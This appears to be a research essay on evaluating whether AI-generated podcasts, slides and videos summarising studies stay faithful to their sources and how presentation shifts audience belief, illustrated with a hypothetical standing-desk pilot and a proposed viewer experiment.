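> For 12 weeks, 120 office workers use standing desks. By the end, their back pain is down by an average of 0.6 points out of ten. We can't tell from this pilot whether the desks helped, because it had no comparison group at ordinary desks. Sore backs often get better without help, and these might have too. The drop itself is also uncertain, with a 95% interval that runs from a rise of 0.1 to a fall of 1.3. The researchers call the result preliminary. To settle the question, someone would have to give half the workers standing desks, leave the other half sitting, and see whose backs improve more.

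This version is still a story, with a question, an obstacle and an ending, but it leaves the question open, as the study does. Without the sentence about ordinary desks, the listener would hear "Did the desks do it?" and get no answer, so an editor could hardly cut that caveat without noticing. The caveat might also survive retelling better than a single word like "preliminary", since models seem to keep a text's main structure and drop its qualifications. Passing both scripts through the same chain of models would be a simple way to test this.

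The script isn't perfectly faithful to its source. The remark that sore backs often get better without help and the design of the next trial both come from background knowledge. A strict checker would flag them, and a careful producer would mark them as additions. A missing comparison works well as a mystery, but the interval is harder to fit into a story because a range of plausible averages isn't an event. A chart would probably explain it better.

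This kind of plot suits a source whose main uncertainty is about the question listeners care about. It would be wrong for a large, well-run trial with a clear result, because an open ending would create doubt the evidence doesn't justify. A writer or a model has to judge how strong the source is before choosing the ending. An instruction to make every summary interesting, like the one Johnson described, leaves that judgment out.

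## Checking words, images and sound against the source

The usual way to check a text summary is to split it into small claims, look for each one in the source, and report the share that the source supports. FactScore, which Sewon Min and colleagues introduced in 2023, works this way, and researchers have since extended the idea to podcasts, slides, charts and narrated videos. These extensions can find errors that a viewer would miss, but they can only check claims, and a warm voice or a pretty picture may not contain any.

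### Counting supported claims

Ali, Mollá-Aliod and Naseem (2026), in *Measuring What Matters Beyond Text*, use an open-source version of FactScore. One language model breaks the summary into atomic claims, each of which states a single checkable thing, such as "The event occurred on Tuesday". A second model compares every claim with the source and gives it a 1 if the source supports it and a 0 if not. The score is the average of these marks:

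score = supported claims / all claims

"For 12 weeks, 120 office workers used standing desks" contains four claims: office workers took part, there were 120 of them, they used standing desks, and they did so for 12 weeks. If a narrator says "12 months" instead, checking each claim separately shows that only the duration is wrong, while checking the sentence as a whole would reject all four claims.

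The score depends on how a checker splits the text, though. Suppose the summary has only one other sentence, which is correct and makes a single claim. With the wrong duration, the summary scores 1 out of 2 by sentences and 4 out of 5 by claims, so two scores are comparable only if the same method produced both lists. The formula also gives every claim equal weight, so a wrong number of workers lowers the score as much as a false statement that the desks cured them. And because the formula counts only what the summary contains, a summary that never mentions that the study had no control group can still score 1.00.

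### One audit, three judges

Whether a source supports a claim also depends on who is judging. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search*, Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello (2026) asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro roughly 2,100 questions on health, economics and general knowledge, and it cited YouTube videos for the claims in its answers. The output was text and the sources were videos, the reverse of a video that summarizes text, but the checking works in much the same way.

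The audit covered 11,943 pairs, each consisting of a claim and the video it cited. Three LLM judges (language models prompted to rate another system's output) compared each claim with the video's transcript, title, description and upload date. The table gives the range of their results across the three subjects.

| Judge | Claims judged unsupported | Most common type of error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.8% to 6.0% | Unverifiable (58% to 82% of errors) |
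| Grok 4.1 Fast | 3.7% to 6.5% | Unverifiable (68% to 82%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 12.2% to 18.7% | Overstated (60% to 66%) |

All three judges had the same instructions, which defined an unverifiable claim as one that adds a specific detail, such as a number or a name, that appears nowhere in the source. They defined an overstated claim as one that exaggerates the source's certainty or scope, for example by changing "might" to "is" or "some" to "all". One video about an eye cancer explained that a faulty gene causes about 40% of cases, and that the fault can be inherited or acquired. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote instead that about 40% of cases involve a mutation "passed down from a parent".

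Most of the gap between the judges comes from how strictly they applied the "overstated" label. Without those verdicts, GPT-5.2's rate for general-knowledge claims would fall from 18.7% to about 7.4%, close to the highest rates from the other two. People differ in strictness too. GPT-5.2 agreed with one human annotator on 94% of a sample of claims and with another on only 82% of a different sample, partly because it flagged 12 claims that the second annotator accepted. A score for a summary of the desk study would therefore mean little without the rubric. A lenient judge might accept "Standing desks reduced workers' back pain", which is the most important way a summary could overstate the study.

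Some claims are hard to classify under any rubric. A video about a rare nail condition explained that the changes become less frequent from the thumb to the other fingers, but Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote that they become less severe. One judge called this claim overstated, another called it unverifiable, and the third called it supported.

The judges could also choose the label "emotion distortion" for a claim that misreads sarcasm or tone in the source. For example, a presenter might joke that standing cures everything, and the summary might report this as her opinion. The judges seem to have found almost no such cases, since the other labels account for all the errors in the published breakdown. But they could easily have missed some, because a transcript preserves little of a speaker's tone.

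The judges had no access to the footage either. In a follow-up, Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello gave Gemini 3 Flash the videos for 1,028 pairs, half of which had earlier counted as unsupported. Of the 997 usable results, 62.6% were now supported, or about 125 more claims than the original half. So roughly a quarter of the apparent errors may have had support on the screen, although a judge may also give a borderline claim a different verdict the second time. For a video summary, checking the transcript alone would instead miss any error that appears only in the pictures.

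Claims that shared fewer nouns with the video, or were less similar in meaning to its transcript, were more often judged unsupported. Rewording may cause errors, but a judge may also accept a claim more readily when it uses the source's own words. The first explanation fits Belem and colleagues' finding that models distort certainty more when they rewrite a sentence as news than when they paraphrase it.

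### Scoring a podcast turn by turn

Dutta and colleagues vary this check by scoring podcast scripts turn by turn instead of counting claims. Their judge gives a turn 5 if the document explicitly supports everything in it, 3 for partial support, and 1 if the turn contradicts the document or is unrelated to it. They collected 1,520 documents from five fields and had several models write a conversation between a host and an expert about each.

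GPT-4o's podcast scripts received the highest average score, 3.89, but GPT-4o was also the judge. When Qwen2.5-72B judged instead, it also rated GPT-4o's scripts above its own, which makes simple favouritism less likely. Scripts about academic papers scored lowest, averaging 3.38 across the models, compared with 4.05 for policy documents.

An average score doesn't show how errors are distributed. A podcast with 12 turns averages 4.0 if every turn gets a 4, a score that allows only very minor inferences. It also averages 4.0 if nine turns get a 5 and the other three, which are entirely invented, get a 1. The second podcast is much worse for a listener who can't tell which turns are invented.

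Ten people also rated 328 of the turns. GPT-4o's scores had an average correlation of 0.63 with theirs, compared with 0.43 for the best older automatic measure, which counts shared words. A correlation of 0.63 leaves more than half of the variation in the human ratings unexplained, so GPT-4o is more useful for comparing systems than for deciding whether a particular turn is faithful.

The team also built a repair system called catch-n-repair. To train its detector, they prompted a model to write podcast turns with plausible but unsupported additions, and a judge sorted the results into 17,561 faithful turns and 9,436 unfaithful ones. They then trained a small model to distinguish the two. During generation, this model checks each new turn against the source. If it flags the turn, the system has the podcast model rewrite it using only facts that the source states explicitly. The rewrite happens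 before the next turn is generated, so later turns are less likely to build on an unsupported claim.

The team tested the system on 40 held-out documents, 20 from the original five fields and 20 from other areas. GPT-4o's average rose from 4.2 to 4.4 on the first set and from 4.0 to 4.4 on the second, and the scripts covered nearly as much of the source as before. All of the models tested improved on both sets. However, the gains were modest, the sets were small, and the scores came from LLM judges, not people. The detector's F1 score, which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms, was also lower on unfaithful turns (67%) than on faithful ones (80%).

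GPT-4o and the other podcast models date from 2024, so their scores are a poor guide to current tools. The repair method should still work with newer models, because it needs only a model that can rewrite its own text. The method is strict, so it would probably remove the remark about ChatGPT from the podcast on transformers, as intended, but it might also remove useful background, such as the remark that sore backs often get better without help.

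All of these scores come from transcripts. For a finished podcast or video, it's safer to transcribe the audio than to check the script, because a synthetic voice can misread a number. Transcription also adds mistakes, so somebody should listen to any passage that fails the check.

### Starting from the source

To find omissions, a checker has to start with the source and ask whether the summary conveys its important points.

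Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *X+Slides*, test slide decks using 8,133 questions about documents on 113 topics. Each question has an expected answer and a supporting passage from the source. Software turns a finished deck into images, reads the visible text and checks whether it answers the questions. It also checks the deck's claims against the source. It ignores speaker notes, so a caveat that appears only in the notes earns no credit. In a smaller test, NotebookLM's decks conveyed up to 85% of the information that mattered to their audience, weighted by importance, compared with up to 71% for DeepPresenter and 59% for SlideTailor, two research systems.

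"Did the pilot have a control group?" would be a good question for the desk study, and a deck that never says would fail it. But another language model first rates how useful each answer is to a specialist, a learner or a decision maker, and the main coverage score excludes questions rated below a cut-off. If the model rated this question below the cut-off for executives, a deck for them could omit the answer and still get full marks. Anyone who uses such a test to check faithfulness should always score some questions, whatever the audience.

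Checking a video requires a record of what viewers see as well as what they hear. Mondal, Garimella and colleagues (2026), in *A Good Talk Doesn't Look Like a Summary, It Teaches You!*, store each slide with its timing, its narration and a model's written description of the visuals. For a question about a paper, their system lists the claims needed to answer it, ranks them by importance, and checks whether the video states each claim and whether the paper supports the video's version. In their example, the question is why a paper's language-processing method generalizes well. One video left out the final step of the explanation, while another included it but overstated the strength of its causal link.

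For the desk study, this could catch both a missing caveat and an exaggerated "so". How well it checks pictures depends on the written description. If the description is just "a chart about back pain", it leaves out the slope of the line, so the check can't assess it.

### Asking questions about pictures

TIFA, which Yushi Hu and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses specific questions to check whether an image matches its prompt. If the prompt was "a smiling woman at a standing desk", a language model writes questions such as "Is there a woman?" and "Is she smiling?" A second model answers them from the image, and the score is the share of answers that match the prompt.

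*IGenBench*, the test in which the best image model got only about half of its infographics entirely right, applies the same idea to charts. A model turns each sentence of the prompt into a yes-or-no question. The researchers add questions about whether all the data appear, are in the right order, and are drawn at sizes that match the numbers, since prompts often leave these requirements implicit. An ambiguous answer counts as a failure. One prompt asked for 15 bubbles representing the world's most visited websites, and the best model drew 16.

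Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model that answered the questions, agreed closely with human experts (correlation 0.90). That correlation is between average scores over batches of 25 examples, where individual mistakes can cancel out, so agreement on a single question may be lower. None of the other 11 candidate judges reached 0.80.

Both methods compare a picture with its prompt, and in a multimodal summary another model usually writes the prompt. If the prompt is "a line chart of back pain falling steadily over 12 weeks", a picture that matches it will pass, even though the desk study reports no weekly measurements. The questions in a faithfulness check have to come from the study instead. "Does the chart show only one average change?" would catch the invented line, and "Does it show the interval?" would catch a missing interval.

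The same problem affects decoration. *IGenBench* includes questions about icons and illustrations, but they test whether the requested ones are present, not whether the source justifies including them, so the smiling woman would pass if the request included her.

Models may also be poor judges of whether words and pictures agree, even if they judge text well. *MDSEval* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) collected 198 conversations in which someone shared a photo, along with five AI-written summaries of each. Human experts labelled every summary sentence as faithful, unfaithful to the text, unfaithful to the image or unfaithful to both. When AI judges chose among the same labels, their balanced accuracy (the average success rate across the labels) stayed below 30%, while guessing would give 25%. The judges included GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, which were small models even in 2024, so current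 ones would probably do better.

### Combining the checks

Ali and colleagues' MM-Eval system gives an illustrated summary a single score that combines text quality, the relevance of the images to the text and the variety of the images. Text quality includes the share of supported claims, coherence, fluency and relevance. The researchers chose the weights to match human ratings of 1,562 news summaries, and text quality received about 79% of the total weight.

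Factual consistency mattered a great deal to the raters. Summaries rated lowest for consistency averaged 1.79 out of 5 for overall quality, and those rated highest averaged 4.24. But to judge consistency, the raters had to compare each summary with its article. Someone who watches a video instead of reading the source can't make that comparison, so they can't mark the video down for the same faults.

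MM-Eval's agreement with the human ratings was moderate, with a Kendall's τ of 0.374. Ignoring ties, this means that MM-Eval put two summaries in the same order as the raters about 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Ali and colleagues recommend MM-Eval for broad comparisons and suggest human evaluation when systems are close.

The image measures would not help detect persuasive distortion, because neither measures what a picture conveys about the source. A non-probative image is by definition related to its claim, so the photo of the woman at her standing desk should score well on relevance. If it replaced an unrelated photo, the summary's MM-Eval score might rise slightly, even though the truthiness experiments suggest that related photos are the ones that make claims seem truer.

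*Helping Figures Tell their Story!* (Mondal, Baghirov and Boyd-Graber, 2026) describes MINARD, which has the narrower task of turning a diagram from a scientific paper into a narrated video that highlights each part as the narrator explains it. The evaluation extracts claims from the narration and checks them against the paper and the figure, then separately checks any added background against outside references. Because it measures faithfulness separately from factual correctness, the remark about ChatGPT would fail the first check and pass the second. With GPT-5 writing the narration, MINARD scored 0.82 on background knowledge, compared with 0.45 for an earlier system, but the two scored almost the same on faithfulness to the paper.

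The evaluation also checks whether the highlighted part of the figure is the one under discussion. In one set of videos, the narration never explained 9% to 14% of the parts that MINARD highlighted, compared with 28% to 36% for the next-best method. This check improves on asking whether a picture suits the topic, because highlighting is part of what a video communicates. But every video uses the paper's own figure, and the researchers left out charts, so the evaluation doesn't cover invented pictures or misleading slopes.

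The best AI judge's faithfulness ratings correlated with human ratings at τ = 0.76, about twice MM-Eval's figure. However, the human ratings came from one PhD student, and judging whether a paper supports a claim is a narrower task than judging a summary's overall quality.

This evaluation deliberately excludes style. The model that extracts claims must avoid "rhetorical language or stylistic phrasing", and the people who ranked the videos had to disregard voice and colour unless these interfered with understanding. Both rules make sense for judging an explanation of a diagram, but they also mean that a change of voice would affect the result only if it made the narrator hard to follow.

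### A score that stays at 0.83

Suppose a new video about the desk study has three scenes and a neutral narrator. A checker reads the transcript, the on-screen text and the chart, and extracts 12 claims.

| Scene | Narration and picture | Extracted claims | Supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "For 12 weeks, 120 office workers used standing desks." The background is blank. | Office workers took part. There were 120 of them. They used standing desks. The pilot lasted 12 weeks. | 4 of 4 |
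| 2 | "The desks cut their back pain by an average of 0.6 points on a ten-point scale." A chart titled "Pain by week" falls at every step. | Pain fell on average. The average fall was 0.6 points. The scale had ten points. The desks caused the fall. Pain fell every week. | 3 of 5 |
| 3 | "The 95% interval runs from a rise of 0.1 to a fall of 1.3. The pilot had no control group, and its authors call the result preliminary." The background is blank. | The interval runs from a rise of 0.1 to a fall of 1.3. There was no control group. The authors call the result preliminary. | 3 of 3 |

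The study supports 10 of the 12 claims, so the score is 10/12, or 0.83. The check found the causal claim and the invented chart, both of which an editor can now fix.

Suppose the producer leaves those errors in, replaces the blank background in the first scene with a photo of a smiling woman at a standing desk, and has the whole script read in an excited voice. The transcript and the chart stay the same. If the checker treats the photo as decoration, the list still has 12 claims, the study supports 10 of them, and the score remains 0.83.

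The formula doesn't measure what viewers believe, so the score can't detect persuasive distortion. It would be the same whether the new photo and excited voice raised viewers' confidence that the desks work by 20 points or had no effect. Fixing the two errors would raise the score to 1.00 even if the photo and voice stayed.

Other changes to the video would affect the score in different ways.

| Change to the original video | New score | What would catch the change |
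|---|---|---|
| Remove the weekly chart | 10/11 = 0.91 | The claim score, if the checker reads charts |
| Add "This proves that standing desks work" | 10/13 = 0.77 | The claim score, if the judge is strict about overstatement |
| Drop the word "preliminary" and the clause around it | 9/11 = 0.82 | A rubric that asks about hedges |
| Drop the missing control group | 9/11 = 0.82 | Questions written from the study |
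| Add the decorative photo | 10/12 = 0.83 | A comparison of audiences |
| Make the voice excited | 10/12 = 0.83 | A comparison of audiences |

Leaving out the control group lowers the score by only 0.01, the same as leaving out the statement that the scale had ten points. In both cases the formula counts one fewer supported claim, and it doesn't account for how the control group changes the meaning of the other claims.

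A checker could also list every picture that has no basis in the study, or ask a few listeners how certain the narrator sounds and compare their answers with the study's wording. These notes on presentation would include the photo and the excited voice, and a careful producer might act on them. But only an experiment with viewers could show whether either one changed what they believe.

### What does a picture claim?

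The score stayed at 0.83 only because the checker decided that the photo conveyed no claims about the study. Another checker could reasonably disagree, and her score would depend on what she thinks the photo means.

| Reading of the photo | Claims added | Score |
|---|---|---|
| It is only decoration. | None | 10/12 = 0.83 |
| People used standing desks at work in the study. | One, supported | 11/13 = 0.85 |
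| A participant felt better, and her improvement was typical. | Two, unsupported | 10/14 = 0.71 |

The same photo can therefore raise the score, lower it or leave it unchanged. The second reading is particularly awkward because a producer can raise the score by adding pictures of things the narrator has already mentioned. A checker can avoid this by counting each claim once, which would bring the score back to 0.83.

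Tone of voice causes similar disagreements. One listener may think an excited narrator is just cheerful, while another thinks she is implying that the finding is important. If the second listener counts this as a thirteenth claim, the score falls to 10/13, or 0.77, because the study doesn't support that claim.

Viewers can't tell from a photo alone whether the producer means it as a record of the study, an example of a standing desk or decoration. People can disagree even when checking a written sentence against a photo. In *MDSEval*, the experts sometimes failed to reach a majority on whether a sentence was faithful, so the researchers arranged another round of labelling. Listing the claims in a picture should be harder, because nobody has written them down first.

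A checker can separate what a picture shows from what it implies. Most people will agree that the photo shows a smiling woman at a standing desk. To find out what it implies, several people who haven't read the study could watch the video and independently write down what they concluded about the study from the picture. The checker would then report how many people named each claim, and give the score both with and without the claims from pictures. An LLM judge could suggest possible interpretations, but only viewers' responses can show which ones people actually take from the video.

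A simple majority rule would discard useful information. If three out of ten viewers take the woman for a participant, the photo would count as not implying this, even though it misinformed three people. Viewers should disagree less about the direction of an effect shown in a chart, but they may still differ on whether a steep line means that the effect is large or that it is certain.

The producer can settle some of these questions in advance with a caption. Captioning the photo "Participant, week 12" makes a claim that any checker can mark as unsupported, while "illustration, not a participant" lets the checker leave the photo off the list.

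## Measuring what the audience comes to believe

Even when a caption makes clear what a producer meant by a photo, researchers have to study viewers to learn what they took from it. Nobody seems to have published an experiment that checks narrated, illustrated summaries against their sources and also measures what the audience believes afterwards. Studies of text, photos, podcasts and chatbots already use the necessary methods, and a single experiment could combine them.

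### What existing evaluations leave out

The closest published evaluation, *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) by Alessa, Somane and colleagues, combined a source check with a test on people, but used only text. For the source check, the researchers compared AI summaries with their sources and found that the sentiment had changed in 26.42% of cases. The test on people was the San Diego experiment, in which participants were keener to buy products after reading chatbot summaries of the reviews. According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, the researchers chose examples with extreme changes for this test, so a typical summary would probably have a smaller effect. They also asked participants about buying, not about belief in a claim.

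Evaluations of video summaries tend to ask people what they think of the videos. In *PaperTok* (2026), 118 researchers and members of the public rated AI-generated videos about research papers on 11 scales. Knowing that the videos were AI-generated lowered trust for 66.7% of the researchers and 36.0% of the other participants. These ratings can help designers, but viewers may find a video trustworthy whether or not it has made them too sure of its main claim. In their podcast experiment, Wang and colleagues did measure listeners' attitudes before and after listening. Two of them confirmed that each podcast took the intended side, but the team reported no check of the podcasts' claims against the sources.

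A much larger experiment on chatbots gives a good reason to measure both. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults take part in text conversations about politics. Nineteen language models tried to persuade people on 707 issues. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Another model rated the accuracy of 466,769 claims from the conversations. On a sample of claims, its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

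Methods that made the chatbots more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate, so measuring only persuasion would tend to favor less accurate chatbots. Concentrating on facts and evidence was the most persuasive of eight strategies, which included storytelling. It shifted opinions by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for a simple instruction to be persuasive. But when a March 2025 version of GPT-4o followed this strategy, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% otherwise.

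The false claims may not have caused the extra persuasion. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make things up, its claims became slightly less accurate but it was no more persuasive. The number of checkable claims predicted persuasion better, and each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. These results come from conversations, and the researchers checked whether claims were true, not whether they matched a source document. A summary is more like the fixed 200-word messages in the same study, which shifted opinions by six or seven points, about two thirds as much as a conversation.

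### Seven versions of one summary

The proposed experiment varies the images (none, decorative or evidence-like), the delivery (text, a neutral voice or two expressive hosts) and the script (a plain account or a story). Testing every combination would require 18 versions, but seven are enough to test each cause. Each participant would get one version, chosen at random.

| Version | Script | Delivery | Images | Compare with | Effect tested |
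|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | Plain account | Text | None | | |
| Neutral voice | Plain account | Neutral voice | None | Plain text | Listening instead of reading |
| Decorated | Plain account | Neutral voice | Decorative | Neutral voice | Decoration |
| Evidence-like | Plain account | Neutral voice | Evidence-like | Decorated | Apparent evidence |
| Hosts | Plain account | Expressive hosts | None | Neutral voice | Expressive delivery |
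| Story | Story | Text | None | Plain text | Storytelling |
| Full production | Story | Expressive hosts | Evidence-like | Plain text | Everything together |

Some of these comparisons vary more than one thing at once. The neutral voice differs from the text in more than sound, because listeners can't easily go back over a sentence. That difference is part of the format, so researchers who want to know how people respond to real summaries should leave it in. The hosts differ from the neutral voice in both number and expressiveness, and adding a single expressive voice would separate these effects. The hosts also have to divide the same sentences between them without adding "right" or "exactly", which will make the podcast sound odd.

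The evidence-like version keeps the words fixed but adds content, such as a steep line or a captioned participant. If belief rises, part of that rise would be a reasonable response to false evidence. Adding a version with an accurate chart of the interval would show whether seeing it makes viewers less sure that the desks work.

The experiment could use 20 source documents, with each person seeing a summary of one, because with only one document a single odd picture could produce the whole result. In King-Nyberg's experiments, some photos even made people less likely to believe a claim. Half of the documents should report strong evidence, since otherwise a video that made people doubt everything would look like a success.

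### Keeping the words fixed

Researchers can change a voice or a picture without changing the script, but turning the script into a story requires different words. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) notes that it is hard to produce texts that differ only in how persuasive they are. Asking a model for different persuasive styles changes the length substantially, and limiting the length can make the text less persuasive. If the story also contains more facts, its persuasive effect may come from those facts, as the results of Hackenburg and colleagues suggest.

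A partial solution is to use identical sentences about the study in both versions and change only the text around them. The plain account could open with "This is a summary of a pilot study about standing desks in offices." The story could open with "Can a new desk fix a bad back? Researchers decided to find out." Both openings have 13 words, and the same four sentences follow. Even so, "decided to find out" hints that the researchers got an answer.

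Reordering sentences is the only narrative choice that leaves the wording unchanged. Adding a protagonist such as Maria, for example, also adds new claims. The researchers should therefore run both scripts through the same claim check and publish the results, so that readers can see what else changed. Several writers should also write a story for each document, or the experiment may measure one writer's talent.

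### What to ask the audience

The order of the questions matters, because asking whether there was a control group would remind people that there wasn't one. A sensible order is:

1. How likely is it that standing desks reduce back pain, from 0 to 100? (People would answer this for several claims, some of which the study supports.)
2. How strong is the study's evidence for each claim, from 0 to 100?
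3. What weaknesses did the study have, if any?
4. According to the study, is each of these statements true or false? (The list would include plausible statements that appear nowhere in the study, such as "Workers took fewer sick days".)

The questions about belief and evidence help separate the possible causes. If decoration works through a feeling of ease, it may raise belief without making the evidence seem stronger, while a fake chart should raise both belief and the perceived strength of the evidence. The question about weaknesses measures whether people remember the hedges. Coders who don't know which version each person saw should mark the answers. The true-or-false statements give the hit and false-alarm rates, which together show how well people tell true statements from false ones (discrimination). *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) used a similar task, in which people judged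 correct and incorrect AI answers about science articles.

Participants would answer the same questions at least 48 hours later without seeing the summary again. Since people can remember and repeat their earlier answers, a separate group should answer only in the later session. Some of the summary's effect will probably have faded by then. In the chatbot experiment, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month.

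Researchers usually want to exclude people who didn't pay attention. Wang and colleagues recruited 550 people and kept 483, partly based on how long they spent on the material and how well they answered questions about it. Such exclusions are risky when the experiment compares a dull format with a lively one. If more readers than viewers lose interest, the remaining readers will be more diligent than the remaining viewers, and the comparison will no longer be between randomly assigned groups. The main analysis should include everyone who was assigned a version and answered the questions.

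### Asking experts what the source warrants

Five specialists would read the full desk study and rate how sure a careful reader should be of each claim, based on that study alone. They should not see any of the summaries or know which claims the researchers expect viewers to overrate. It may help to ask them first how likely each claim is given everything they know, because experts who have just used their outside knowledge in one answer should find it easier to leave it out of the next.

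Suppose the experts rate the claim that standing desks reduce back pain at 20, 25, 30, 35 and 40. The warranted belief is the median, 30. If text readers average 40 and viewers 55, the upward distortion is 15 points whichever expert is right, because no expert's rating is higher than the text readers' average. But if the expert who gave 40 had given 60 instead, the distortion would be zero if that expert were right and 15 if any of the others were.

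The researchers should find out why she disagrees. The experts could write down their reasons, read one another's anonymous reasons, and rate the claim again without having to agree. Sometimes the experts disagree because the claim is ambiguous. "Standing desks reduce back pain" could mean that pain falls on average or that it falls for most people, and a clearer version would end the dispute. If the experts still disagree about the evidence, the researchers should report the distortion as a range, from 0 to 15 in this case. The difference between viewers and text readers doesn't depend on the experts, so the researchers can report it either way.

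### How many people it takes

The experiment should be able to detect a difference of d = 0.20, or about four points out of 100, which is roughly the effect of decorative photos on trivia claims. For two groups of equal size, the number of people needed in each is roughly:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² = 2 × 7.84 / 0.04 ≈ 390

The 1.96 comes from testing at the 5% level, and the 0.84 comes from requiring an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it exists. Seven versions therefore need about 2,730 people, and all 18 need about 7,020. At the £9 an hour that Wang and colleagues paid, a 20-minute session costs £3 per person, so the total is about £8,200 for seven versions or £21,000 for 18, before fees and the delayed session.

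Those figures are optimistic for two reasons. First, the table lists six comparisons, and testing each at the 5% level gives roughly a one-in-four chance of at least one false positive. Correcting for this requires about 605 people per group, or 4,200 in total. Second, the effects may be smaller than assumed. In the experiment by Wittenberg and colleagues, video increased agreement with a message by only about 0.1 standard deviations more than a transcript did. Even at the 5% level, detecting d = 0.10 requires about 1,570 people per group, and groups of 390 would have less than a three-in-ten chance of finding it.

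Testing all 18 versions would take fewer people if the researchers wanted only average effects. With 66 people per version, or 1,188 in total, each image condition would have 396 people, enough to compare decorative images with none across all the scripts and deliveries. But an average could hide an effect that occurs only with narration. To test whether pictures matter more in a story than in a plain account, researchers would have to compare two differences. That would take about 780 people in each of four groups, even if the gap between those differences were as large as d = 0.20.

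A study needs far fewer participants if each person sees several versions, because this removes most of the variation between people. The number needed is then 2 × (1 − r) × 7.84 / d², where r is the correlation between a person's scores with the two versions. In King-Nyberg's first four experiments, the correlation between acceptance of claims with and without photos was about 0.39 when people judged them immediately. At that value, a study would need about 240 people instead of 780. The correlation would probably be lower for single summaries than for averages of 28 claims, which would raise the number needed.

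People who see illustrated and plain claims side by side can contrast them, however, and the effect of decorative photos may depend on that contrast. Participants would also learn what the questions are about and start looking for a control group. As a compromise, each person could see summaries of three different studies in three versions, in random order. The researchers would analyse all three summaries for precision, then separately analyse the first one each person saw. If the effect were much smaller in the first summaries, contrast or practice would be a likely reason, although confirming such a difference could take thousands of participants.

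Asking people's opinion of standing desks beforehand would help too. If those opinions correlated at 0.7 with the later ratings, adjusting for them would reduce the number of people needed to about 200 per group. However, the early question might make viewers wary.

### Reporting the results

The invented results below are for two videos about the desk study. The plain video has a neutral voice and a blank screen, but its narrator wrongly says the 12-week pilot lasted 12 months. The polished video has an excited narrator, decorative scenes and no mistakes in the script.

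| Measure | Plain video | Polished video |
|---|---|---|
| Claims that the study supports | 9 of 10 (0.90) | 10 of 10 (1.00) |
| Key points covered | 6 of 7 (0.86) | 7 of 7 (1.00) |
| Warranted belief that the desks reduce pain | 30 | 30 |
| Belief after reading the video's script | 40 | 40 |
| Belief after watching the video | 41 | 55 |
| Upward distortion (95% interval) | 1 (0 to 4) | 15 (12 to 18) |
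| Supported claims accepted | 80% | 84% |
| Unsupported claims accepted | 30% | 42% |
| Discrimination, d′ | 1.37 | 1.20 |
| Response criterion, c | −0.16 | −0.40 |
| Viewers who recalled the missing control group | 62% | 48% |
| Belief 48 hours after watching | 40 | 50 |

A claim checker would rate the polished video higher because it gets full marks for support and coverage. But its viewers are 25 points more confident than the study warrants, and 15 of those points come from the presentation. They also accept more of the unsupported claims and are worse at telling them from supported ones. No correction to the script would fix the polished video, whereas an editor could fix the error in the plain one in a minute by changing "months" to "weeks".

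The table also shows that both scripts leave readers ten points too sure, which the distortion score alone would hide.

### One score or several

A single score lets people rank summary tools and gives developers one measure to improve. If researchers don't combine the results, readers will do it in their heads, with weights that nobody can inspect.

The ranking depends on choices that the data don't determine, such as how to scale distortion. Suppose the score is the average of claim support, coverage and (1 − distortion/100). The polished video then scores higher, at 0.95 to the plain video's 0.92. But a distortion of 100 points hardly ever happens, so someone could reasonably treat 20 points as the worst case and divide by 20 instead. The plain video then scores higher, at 0.90 to 0.75.

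An average also lets a producer make up for misleading viewers by covering more facts. Minimum standards prevent this. A buyer could require that a video make no error about the main result, mention every limitation that the experts consider essential, and cause an upward distortion of less than five points. The buyer could then rank the videos that pass by coverage or price. Setting the limits still takes judgement, but minimum standards seem better than a combined score for anything that people will use to make decisions.

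### Can a model stand in for the audience?

Paying thousands of people to watch every new video would be impractical, so developers will be tempted to ask a language model how viewers would respond. Some evidence supports this approach. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate the participants in 70 American survey experiments. Its predictions correlated at 0.85 with the actual effects and were at least as accurate as those of human forecasters.

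A model whose predictions correlate highly with results across many different experiments may still be unable to detect a four-point difference between two videos. In *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, Li and Ji (2026) simulated 59,508 people from 62 countries in an experiment on climate messages. Three small models missed the true effects by an average of about nine points out of 100, twice the error of simple statistical baselines. The errors were smaller for beliefs than for actions, and larger models might do better. But the prompt that made individual answers most realistic made the estimated effects less accurate in eight of nine cases, which suggests that realistic answers are a poor guide to accurate effects.

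One promising approach is to finetune language models to predict how people respond. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, trained models on 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments. In studies it had not seen, the best model's predictions matched the distribution of human answers 26% better than those of the version without this training. This greater realism may or may not make the model better at predicting the effect of a photo or a voice.

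Newer models still have trouble predicting how people's opinions will change. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) compared six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, with 391 people who had read comments on topics such as universal basic income. The models' simulated opinions changed more often than people's did, but by less, and the models couldn't predict which comments people would find convincing. They also needed to know each person's initial opinion to make useful predictions.

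*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) used replies from an online forum where people say whether an argument has changed their mind. Half of the replies had succeeded, so guessing would misjudge half of them. Eight models, including GPT-5.5, misjudged 41% to 46%. People were slightly more likely to be persuaded by confident wording, but it had no detectable effect on the models, which also gave too little weight to appeals to emotion. An excited narrator adds confidence and emotion to a script, so a simulated audience might miss the distortion that the experiment is meant to find.

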